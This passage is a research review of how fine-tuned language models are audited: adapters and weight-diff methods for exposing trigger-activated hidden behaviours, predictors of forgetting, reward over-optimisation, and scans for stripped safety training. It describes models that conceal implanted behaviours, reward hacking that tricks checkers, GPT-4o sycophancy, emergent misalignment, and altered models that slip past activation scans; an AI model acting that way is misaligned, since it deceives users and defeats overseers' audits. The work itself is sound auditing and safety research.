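Size and rank don't say what a model learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own update. Their method, *diff interpretation tuning*, relies on low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model without changing the originals. It has three steps:

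1. Create thousands of fine-tunes of one model, each with a known change, such as a fondness for a particular topic.
2. Train a single adapter that works with all of them. With the adapter attached, each fine-tune should answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?" correctly.
3. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same model and ask the same question.

In the main experiment, each fine-tune had a hidden topic that appeared only if the user's message began with a secret code. One version of Qwen3-8B brought up basketball when given its code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. The adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for having another model guess from 20 ordinary responses.

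The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character at a random position in the message, scoring 4.58. This is an advantage over comparing texts, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. The adapter was trained only on the smallest possible LoRA updates, but it worked on larger ones too. It also worked on ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, though less reliably for one of the two models tested.

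In a second experiment, each model was fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about one event, and a new adapter was trained to recover the headline. This adapter also beat the text-based methods. But the adapter for one task was essentially useless for the other, so an auditor has to know in advance what kind of change to look for. The topic adapter was also trained only on fine-tunes with a hidden topic, so it might well name one for a model that has none. An auditor should therefore try it on harmless fine-tunes first.

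A simpler method needs no training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, reduces each matrix's update to its strongest direction and adds only that back to the base model. If the largest singular value is σ₁, with output direction u₁ and input direction v₁, the new matrix is

W_base + σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

The hope is that an implanted behaviour lies mostly in this direction, so the reduced model will show it more clearly. The reduced update would keep half of the energy in the worked example at the start of this section, but only about 4 per cent in Altaf's SFT run on Qwen.

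The paper tests this on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. The models are trained not to disclose these behaviours when asked. Keeping only the strongest direction gave substantially better results than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. The method therefore helps most on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had already found easier to audit.

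Altaf's controls suggest that a dominant direction is not evidence of a hidden behaviour. Every fine-tune he measured had a few unusually strong directions, and the strongest came from training on shuffled text. An auditor therefore has to look at what the reduced model does.

Attempts to detect backdoors from summaries of the weight change have had mixed results. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests a detector based on the singular directions of weight differences. It scored 0.456, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The paper's own detector reached 0.721, but only when given examples of backdoored training runs for comparison. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the weight change. It found most of the backdoors classed as redirects but missed most other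 kinds of hidden rule.

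## Which measures predict how much of the earlier ability survives?

If a distance between two models closely tracked forgetting, developers could use it as an early warning of losses in abilities they hadn't thought to test. To find one, researchers fine-tune a model many times, record how far each version moved and how much it forgot, and check which distance best tracks the forgetting. Most of these studies put a model that has already had alignment training through one more stage of training. Below, "starting model" means the model before that stage.

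### Nine distances on one small network

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the widest comparison, using a three-layer network far smaller than any language model. The network labels images of handwritten digits and clothing. For a digit, any label of the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 may be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Language tasks can also have many right answers. The researchers pretrained the network on both kinds of image, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell.

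The researchers used reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and SFT with several sets of labels. In one set, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were labeled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. They ran each method with fifteen learning rates and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave about 500 networks per method. For each distance, they fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of that distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for.

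| What they compared | Distance | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities on digits | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| | Total variation | 0.80 |
| | Euclidean distance (L2) | 0.56 |
| Activations | Sum of absolute differences (L1) | 0.52 |
| | Euclidean distance (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute differences (L1) | 0.34 |
| | L2, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
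| | Largest singular value of the update | 0.58 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, though only slightly better than reverse KL. Total variation did worse, possibly because it can't exceed 1 and so levels off once the two models' output distributions barely overlap. With the activation distances, reinforcement learning and SFT fell on separate curves, so the same distance went with different amounts of forgetting depending on the training method.

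The importance-weighted distance between weights was the most surprising failure. It uses data from the old task to count a weight more heavily if that task depends on it, yet it did far worse than a KL computed only on digits. The researchers could not score the rank or sparsity of the update, because every update had full rank and the sparsity came only from rounding.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a KL on digits predicts errors on clothing. Part of the reason may be that both tasks use the same ten outputs, so training that pushes even digits towards output 0 may push some clothing there too. Language models also share their outputs between tasks, but they have many thousands of them, so the link between KL and errors could well be looser.

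To go beyond correlation, the researchers constructed *oracle labels* for SFT, which make every answer correct while staying as close as possible in KL to the starting network. SFT on these labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as that network. So SFT can cause very little forgetting if the labels are right. But the test doesn't show that KL itself is the cause, because labels that require a smaller change in the outputs probably also require smaller changes in the activations and weights.

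### Why training on the model's own answers stays close

Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and gives a probability of 0.50 to the label "2", 0.30 to "4", 0.19 to "7" and 0.01 to "0". The oracle removes "7", the only wrong label, and scales up the others to about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. The reverse KL from the starting network is −log 0.81, or 0.21 nats. Labelling every even digit "0" would also give perfect accuracy, but at a reverse KL of −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. (The forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the probability of "7" drops to zero, but minimising it as that probability approaches zero leads to the same oracle.)

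Reinforcement learning tends towards the oracle's solution because the network samples its own labels. It mostly samples "2" and "4", which the reward makes more likely, and almost never "0". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with a right-or-wrong reward, this process converges to the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting distribution. The proof assumes a convenient family of distributions that neural networks don't generally form, so it explains the tendency in real models but doesn't guarantee that they reach this solution.

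They found the same tendency in Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the model learned the new tasks with almost no loss on six older benchmarks. With SFT on answers from stronger models, the better it learned the new task, the more its scores on those benchmarks fell.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples (*on-policy* data) and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these two differences, the researchers tried a method that samples from the current model but trains only on the correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which trains on stored good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. The on-policy samples therefore seem to matter more than the penalty on wrong answers.

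Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. But one of their experiments doesn't fit the oracle argument well. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and used only the correct ones for SFT. These labels should be almost ideal, since the oracle also discards the model's wrong answers. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on MMLU questions, lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks. It lost less, 28.9 points, when trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

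A likely explanation is that a few fixed samples represent the model's own distribution poorly. Training can keep raising the probability of those answers long after it has removed the wrong ones. In tests with two Qwen models, generating new samples at the start of each epoch resulted in little or no forgetting. However, in a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that even on-policy training began to cause forgetting when the new task lay far from anything the model already did.

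### Does KL predict forgetting in language models?

In the Qwen experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, a quadratic curve in forward KL predicted the loss of earlier ability with an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the remaining variation to noise in the estimates. They give no language-model results for the other eight distances, so the ranking in the table is based only on the small network.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across 18 runs with two small models, three training tasks and three methods, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop in performance on other tasks (a linear R² of 0.27). The KL values range from 0.4 to 1,255, so a few extreme runs could have distorted this figure, but the rank correlation was almost the same, at 0.54. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL of 3.0, while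 Llama 3.2 1B lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, despite a KL of 70.6.

One problem is that KL values from different tasks aren't comparable. KL was far larger for Countdown than for the other tasks with every method, perhaps because its answers were longer. Among the six instruction-following runs, ranking by KL gives the same order as ranking by forgetting. The rank correlation is 0.66 for MMLU and 0.49 for Countdown.

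In these runs, GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every combination of model and task. But between the two SFT variants, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons. KL may therefore have predicted forgetting well mainly because it separates on-policy training from the rest, which a developer can do without measuring anything.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested how the average KL per token on the training text relates to the loss of skill in instruction following and mathematics in models that learned new facts from documents.

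| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations for biomedical documents are negative, meaning that runs with a larger KL tended to forget less. However, each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, and none of these comes close. The results neither confirm nor refute the KL relationship.

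Adding a KL penalty is a more direct test, and it gave mixed results. Training Qwen 2.5 3B on the news documents lowered its mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The 7B model's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and still fell to 27.6 with it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found a predictor other than distance. The models lost the most in skills they had gained in post-training, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. Over seven benchmarks, the correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same instruct-model score. If that score happens to be too high on one benchmark, both look larger. But the gains in these skills mostly exceed 20 points, so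 noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The loss on held-out examples of the new task is another candidate. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, argue that a model forgets as this loss rises, because the model is then fitting one particular wording of each answer. In their example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on mathematics, the held-out loss was lowest at step 1,000 and then rose. But two-thirds of the forgetting happened while the loss was still falling. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 66.9 to 52.3 per cent by step 1,000 and ended at 45.2.

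### What an average can hide

All these correlations describe an average over several benchmarks or a few chosen skills. An average can hide a large loss in one skill, as *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, on a single task such as navigation or questions from medical books. The average over ten other benchmarks hardly changed, because scores in science and reasoning rose. But in the worst case, accuracy at counting objects in a picture fell by 67 per cent of its original value. The model still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it described objects that weren't in the image or skipped checking its count.

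Kumar and colleagues expose such losses by ranking the benchmarks from the largest loss to the largest gain and averaging the changes over the worst one, the worst two, and so on. If four benchmarks change by −45, +10, +15 and +20 per cent, the values on this *worst-k curve* are −45, −17.5, −6.7 and 0. The last value, the average over all four benchmarks, would usually be the only one reported.

This statistic should also be compared with its value for an unchanged model, because the worst of ten noisy scores will usually be negative even then. With independent random errors of 2 per cent per benchmark, the worst score would average about −3 per cent. A loss of 67 per cent is far larger than that, but small differences between good methods may be noise.

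These results rule out a general claim that on-policy training is safe, but they don't carry over directly to text-only models, in which Kumar and colleagues found far less forgetting after reinforcement learning. In a small network much like the one Shenfeld and colleagues used, GRPO reduced accuracy on clothing images from 88.7 to 16.7 per cent. The best of twelve methods that restrict the weight changes or alter how the optimiser makes them kept accuracy at about 50 per cent. Penalising changes in the outputs on old images kept it at 86.6 per cent.

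### How much can a KL value guarantee?

Khan and colleagues give a theorem that seems to settle the matter, since it limits how far a score can move for a given KL. Suppose a benchmark gives every answer y a score f(y) between 0 and 1. For one prompt, fine-tuning changes the expected score by

Σ f(y) · [ tuned(y) − base(y) ]

where base(y) and tuned(y) are the answer's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. The sum is largest if f is 1 for every answer that became more likely and 0 for all others. It then equals the probability that moved between answers, which is the total variation. *Pinsker's inequality* says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), so

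change in score ≤ √(KL/2)

Khan and colleagues prove a looser version, √(2·KL), because their derivation counts the moved probability twice. The KL is measured over the whole answer and can be taken in either direction.

| KL per answer (nats) | KL per token over 200 tokens | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 1 point in 100 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 50 points |
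| 2 | 0.01 | 100 points |

At 2 nats, the bound allows a perfect score to fall to zero. A 200-token answer reaches 2 nats with an average of only 0.01 nats per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never allows a change of the full 100 points, but at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, 16 of the 18 KL values are above 2. If these are nats per answer, as seems likely, the first bound couldn't have ruled out a total loss in any of those 16 runs.

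The bound also applies only to the prompts on which someone measured the KL. A model could lose the ability to write Python while its KL on chemistry prompts stayed at zero. To guarantee anything about Python, a developer would need to measure the KL on Python prompts, and could just run the Python benchmark instead. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL on prompts from the new task, so Pinsker's inequality can't explain the relationship they found. That relationship is empirical and may fail for a new model or task.

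The choice of prompts probably matters for penalties too. In Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, GRPO with a KL penalty on the training prompts still lost up to 36 per cent on its worst benchmark. Their method, which penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, had a worst loss of 9.1 per cent. The method also uses a different distance, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. But output distances on text unrelated to the new task seem a promising predictor of forgetting.

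Some researchers now treat KL as a stand-in for forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues train a model to match the predictions of a frozen copy that has read more of the document, and describe minimising the KL between the two as a way to preserve behaviour. They also test the model on seven benchmarks, so their results don't depend on that assumption. On the news documents, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 44.2 per cent on questions about the new facts and 77.7 on instruction following. The best ordinary fine-tune that met the same limit on forgetting scored 36.3 and 76.7. A low KL alone would not show that a model had kept its abilities, because it is disputed whether KL predicts forgetting.

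### Could activations predict better?

Activation distances did poorly in the small network, but Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, found that they did well in CLIP, an image model. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can sort pictures into categories without being trained on those categories. Xia fine-tuned it on satellite images or pet breeds, using four learning rates and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Xia then measured how much of its original accuracy remained on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object, and later repeated the experiment with textures and traffic signs. The table gives the absolute rank correlation between each measure and the remaining accuracy.

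| Measure | Satellite images and pets (48 runs) | Textures and traffic signs (48 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original model | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Change in the final image vector (cosine) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Relative size of the weight update | 0.84 | 0.88 |

CKA measured after the first of six epochs predicted the final ranking equally well, so a developer could stop a bad run early. The measurement needed only about 200 unlabelled images from the new task.

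The 0.96 here is not comparable with the 0.96 for forward KL, because one is a rank correlation and the other is an R². CKA's lead over the other two measures is also uncertain, because the first 48 runs consist of 16 configurations with three random seeds each, and Xia's statistical test couldn't separate CKA from either of them. The highest learning rate was more than 30 times the lowest, and higher rates generally increase both movement and forgetting, which means that many measures of movement would predict forgetting well. Among runs with the same dataset and training method, CKA's average correlation was lower, at 0.79. The study covers one family of models with short training runs on small datasets, and it didn't test KL between outputs.

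Weight distance also clearly failed as a predictor in some cases, since the location of a weight change can matter more than its size. Fine-tuning only the last block of layers at a high learning rate moved the weights further than fine-tuning the full model at a lower rate, but it left 83.8 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 22.3 per cent for the full fine-tune.

The choice of activation measure could explain why the two studies disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues used plain distances between activations, which grow when the activations are rotated or shifted by a constant, while CKA does not change. Their appendix offers some support for this explanation. It compares models on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models. After reaching similar accuracy on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement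 learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56, which matches the difference in forgetting.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the change in CLIP's final image vector is also a plain comparison of coordinates, and it did almost as well as CKA. CLIP classifies a picture directly from that vector, so a change there is very close to a change in output. The training methods also differ. Activation distances failed in the small network because reinforcement learning and SFT fell on different curves, and Xia used no reinforcement learning. Computing CKA for the networks that Shenfeld and colleagues trained would show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of measure. Computing an output KL for the CLIP runs would show how well it predicts the surviving ability there.

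### Does the same circuit survive?

A more detailed approach is to compare which components a model uses before and after training. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, in Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained the model on chemistry questions with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with reinforcement learning.

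To find the heads that matter, they took pairs of questions with different answers, for example about two different molecules. They replaced some heads' activations on one question with those from the other, and trained a mask to pick a small set of heads, called the *circuit*, whose replacement switches the answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. After two epochs, the SFT model's circuit still included 59.0 per cent of those 297 heads, and the circuit of the model trained with reinforcement learning included 72.5 per cent.

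These percentages should be compared with chance, because the circuits cover about half of all heads. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the SFT circuit has 265 heads and retains about 52 per cent of the original ones, while the circuit after reinforcement learning has 296 and retains about 68 per cent. Random sets of those sizes would include 46 and 51 per cent of the original heads. The SFT circuit therefore overlaps with the original only slightly more than chance, and about 5 points of the gap between the methods come from the difference in circuit size. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show how much two masks differ without any fine-tuning.

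Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the model with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities despite having a larger output KL from the starting model. This challenges KL as a predictor, but they don't give the KL values. The larger KL is less surprising because this model had been through both stages of training. Their circuit results concern how the model answers chemistry questions, the new task. They don't show whether the components behind its older abilities survived, so a link between circuits and retention remains a hypothesis.

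### The safety tax

Researchers call the ability a model loses through safety training the *safety tax*, and the loss from alignment training more broadly the *alignment tax*. The 2022 InstructGPT paper reported such a loss on tests including reading comprehension. Increasing the KL penalty never fully restored those scores, and mixing pretraining text into the training worked better. This agrees with the later finding that a penalty computed on the training prompts doesn't reliably protect abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

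None of the studies above measured both distance and lost ability across many safety-training runs, so it is unknown whether forward KL would predict the safety tax as well as it predicts forgetting after training on mathematics or chemistry. It may not, because safety training changes behaviour on harmful requests much more than on ordinary ones. KL measured on the safety-training prompts could therefore be large while general ability stays intact.

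These studies provide more evidence on the reverse case, in which later training damages safety. After SFT on other tasks, three models in the study by Khan and colleagues lost about 4 points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and 25 to 38 points on ARC-Challenge. But multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Refusals could be especially fragile if models lose the most recently acquired skills first, as Padmanabhan and colleagues found for instruction following and mathematics, but they didn't test refusals.

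Measuring how much ability survives requires separating lost ability from new refusals. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of a chemistry benchmark correctly. After safety training, it refuses a tenth of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and answers the rest as accurately as before. Its score falls to 63 per cent, although its ability in chemistry hasn't changed. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the accuracy on answered questions would show this, as long as the model doesn't mainly refuse the hard ones.

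## Which measures predict or reveal unintended changes in behaviour?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

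In the usual checks, the update generally did well on offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it may have been small by most measures of distance between models.

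### Why a single distance is a weak guide

KL and distances between activations measure the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the starting model opens with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. One update raises "Yes" to 90 per cent, and another raises "No" to 90 per cent. Both have a reverse KL of 0.37 nats at that position, but only the first has made the model more agreeable.

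Rare behaviour poses a different problem, because it adds so little to an average. The KL between whole answers splits into three parts, an identity that Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use to study rare failures:

KL(tuned‖base) = d(P‖q) + P · K_bad + (1 − P) · K_other

Here q is the share of the base model's answers that show the bad behaviour and P is the share of the tuned model's. K_bad is the KL between the two models' bad answers, and K_other is the KL between all their other answers. The first term depends only on how often the behaviour occurs:

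d(P‖q) = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of a behaviour from one answer in a million to one in 10,000. The first term is then 0.00036 nats per answer. The second term adds only 0.005 nats, even if the wording of the two models' bad answers differs so much that K_bad is 50 nats. Opening with "Yes" more often, which is harmless, would add about a thousand times as much as the first term.

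The identity also puts an upper limit on the probability of the behaviour, because the first term can't exceed the total, but the limit is loose. If q is one in a million and the measured KL is 5 nats per answer, P could be as high as about 41 per cent. At 0.01 nats, it could still be as high as one in 640.

### When KL does predict a side effect

KL divergence predicts one important side effect, *reward over-optimisation*, in which training pushes the reward model's score so high that the answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, to avoid the cost of collecting many human ratings. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score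 changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain is largest at d = 2, or 4 nats, where it equals 1. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then used it to predict the results of choosing among as many as 60,000 answers, which takes the KL to about 10 nats.

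These curves make KL useful for deciding when to stop a given training method, but not for comparing methods. With reinforcement learning, answers improved and then got worse at much higher KL than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have applied. They also note that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially with little KL. In their runs, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL. It worked like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

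*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. When GPT-4's preferences were used instead of a gold score, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

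Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of KL depends on the preference data. In their simplified model, the gold score can't rise by more than an amount proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL budget and M is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Once K passes log M, a larger budget adds risk without adding any possible gain. For 300,000 relevant comparisons, that point is at about 12.6 nats per answer. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

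Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the highest gold scores with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, but for the smallest proxies a plain log M fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the 12.6 nats shouldn't be read as a limit for reinforcement learning, which increases KL much faster.

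A KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour. When a model is trained on problems that a program can check, some accepted answers solve the problem and others only trick the checker. Both get the same reward, so by the closed-form solution for RLHF, their odds relative to each other stay the same as under the base model. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made such tricks rarer. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty helps only if the base model's mix of real solutions and tricks is better than the mix training would produce without it.

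The gold-score curves might also have missed the GPT-4o problem. Harm appears on them only as a drop in the gold score, but if raters like agreeable answers, the score may rise along with the sycophancy. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is this gap between ratings and what people intend.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a chat model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. The resulting models are convenient for testing measures of unintended change because narrow training data produces a broad side effect.

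The absolute rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning combines unintended changes with harmful behaviour the model already had and what it learned about the training topic. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour as shifts from the original model, and pairs every harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one as a control.

Output probabilities can show the direction of a change in behaviour without sampling. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes fixed pairs of good and bad answers and measures how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one. Its three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, misbehaved in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of answers to other questions. For each model, fine-tuning made the bad answer relatively more likely in at least 49 of the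 50 main pairs and in nine of the ten validation pairs.

The size of the shift was less informative. It averaged 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 on the validation pairs, so the financial model barely stood out despite misbehaving more often. The method also requires bad answers, which here came from the medical model. An auditor looking for an unknown side effect wouldn't have them.

#### Do earlier activations predict which answers go wrong?

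Misaligned models misbehave more on some questions than on others. To find out why, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of bad advice and code (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question, and a judge model scored each answer's harmlessness from 0 to 100.

They then recorded activations on the test questions alone, using the models as they were before this training. A linear model used the squared projections of these activations onto 150 random directions to predict the harmlessness scores after training. Its cross-validated R² was 20 to 50 per cent. Activations from the pretrained model predicted the scores as well as those from the instruct model.

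The activations come from before the training, but fitting the linear model requires fine-tuning the language model and scoring its answers to many questions. The linear model can then predict the scores for other questions about the same fine-tune. It was also fitted to the final score, not the change in score. Some questions leave more room for a harmful answer from any model, and the activations may partly reflect that. Repeating the analysis with each question's score before training subtracted would show whether the activations predict the change itself.

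Zhang and colleagues also compared how the fine-tuning moved activations on the training prompts and on the test prompts. They reconstructed the movement on each test prompt from the average movement and the 128 main directions of movement on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the reconstructed and real movement reached about 0.7 to 0.9, which is a substantial overlap for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

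Fine-tuning moved activations most similarly for prompts whose original activations were similar. At the middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt's original activations and the main directions of the training prompts accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the reconstruction score, compared with 3 per cent when random directions were used. At the last layer, overlap with the main directions accounted for only 26 per cent. These results support a simple account in which a model learns a new way to respond to the training prompts and applies it to any prompt it represents similarly.

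The experiment doesn't show that the overlap is linked to misalignment, though. Fine-tuning on good medical advice might also move training and test prompts in shared directions, just as ordinary chat tuning produces the same large shift on harmful and harmless requests. The activation analysis covers three fine-tunes, all on harmful or insecure data, and Zhang and colleagues leave fine-tunes on harmless data to future work.

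#### Moving towards a known persona

Researchers who are worried about a particular trait can check whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards it. One way is to use a *persona vector*, the difference between a model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait, such as malice, and when it is prompted to suppress that trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), work in 2025 found that these vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning.

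That prediction can fail under another training method. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. The model moved along the persona direction when they trained a low-rank adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. When they steered a smaller model away from that direction during full fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent, while steering by a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition with only one seed, so the exact figures may not replicate. But an auditor who checked only this direction could have judged a badly misaligned model safe.

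### An internal check for altered safety training

People often modify openly released models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a scan that looks for such changes without asking the model to write anything. The scan uses 16 pairs of requests that look alike but differ in harm, such as building an explosive device and building a birdhouse. It records the activations at the last token, draws a line from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and computes

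separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ

where μ is the average position of each group along the line and σ is the typical spread within a group. Messenger repeats this at layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the model's depth and keeps the highest value.

He applied the scan to 14 models: seven standard instruction-tuned models, two base models and five that other people had altered. He gave each model 20 harmful requests and counted how often it complied. Models with higher separation complied less often (correlation −0.55, p = 0.04). The rank correlation was −0.42 and not statistically significant, so the relationship is suggestive at best.

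Thresholds set on 13 models and tested on the remaining one, with each model left out in turn, classified ten of the 14 correctly. The score is also noisy. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95 per cent intervals had a median width of 3.4, and 62 per cent of them included the pass mark of 3.5. Using the same 16 pairs to draw the line and to measure the separation biases the score upwards. One model's score of 8.37 was above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

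Two altered models scored 4.5 and 5.5, well above the pass mark, yet complied with nearly every harmful request. In one, the alteration had kept the two groups apart but rotated the line between them. A second test is meant to catch this by comparing the line with the original model's. To pass, a model needs a cosine above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20 per cent. But at the layer the scan selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 per cent, so this model would pass the second test too. It would fail only if the auditor checked other layers, where the cosine falls as low as 0.70.

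The other model had kept both the separation and the direction. Internally, it still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but that distinction no longer led it to refuse. No threshold on the separation score can detect this change, because the score measures whether the model represents harm, not how it responds.

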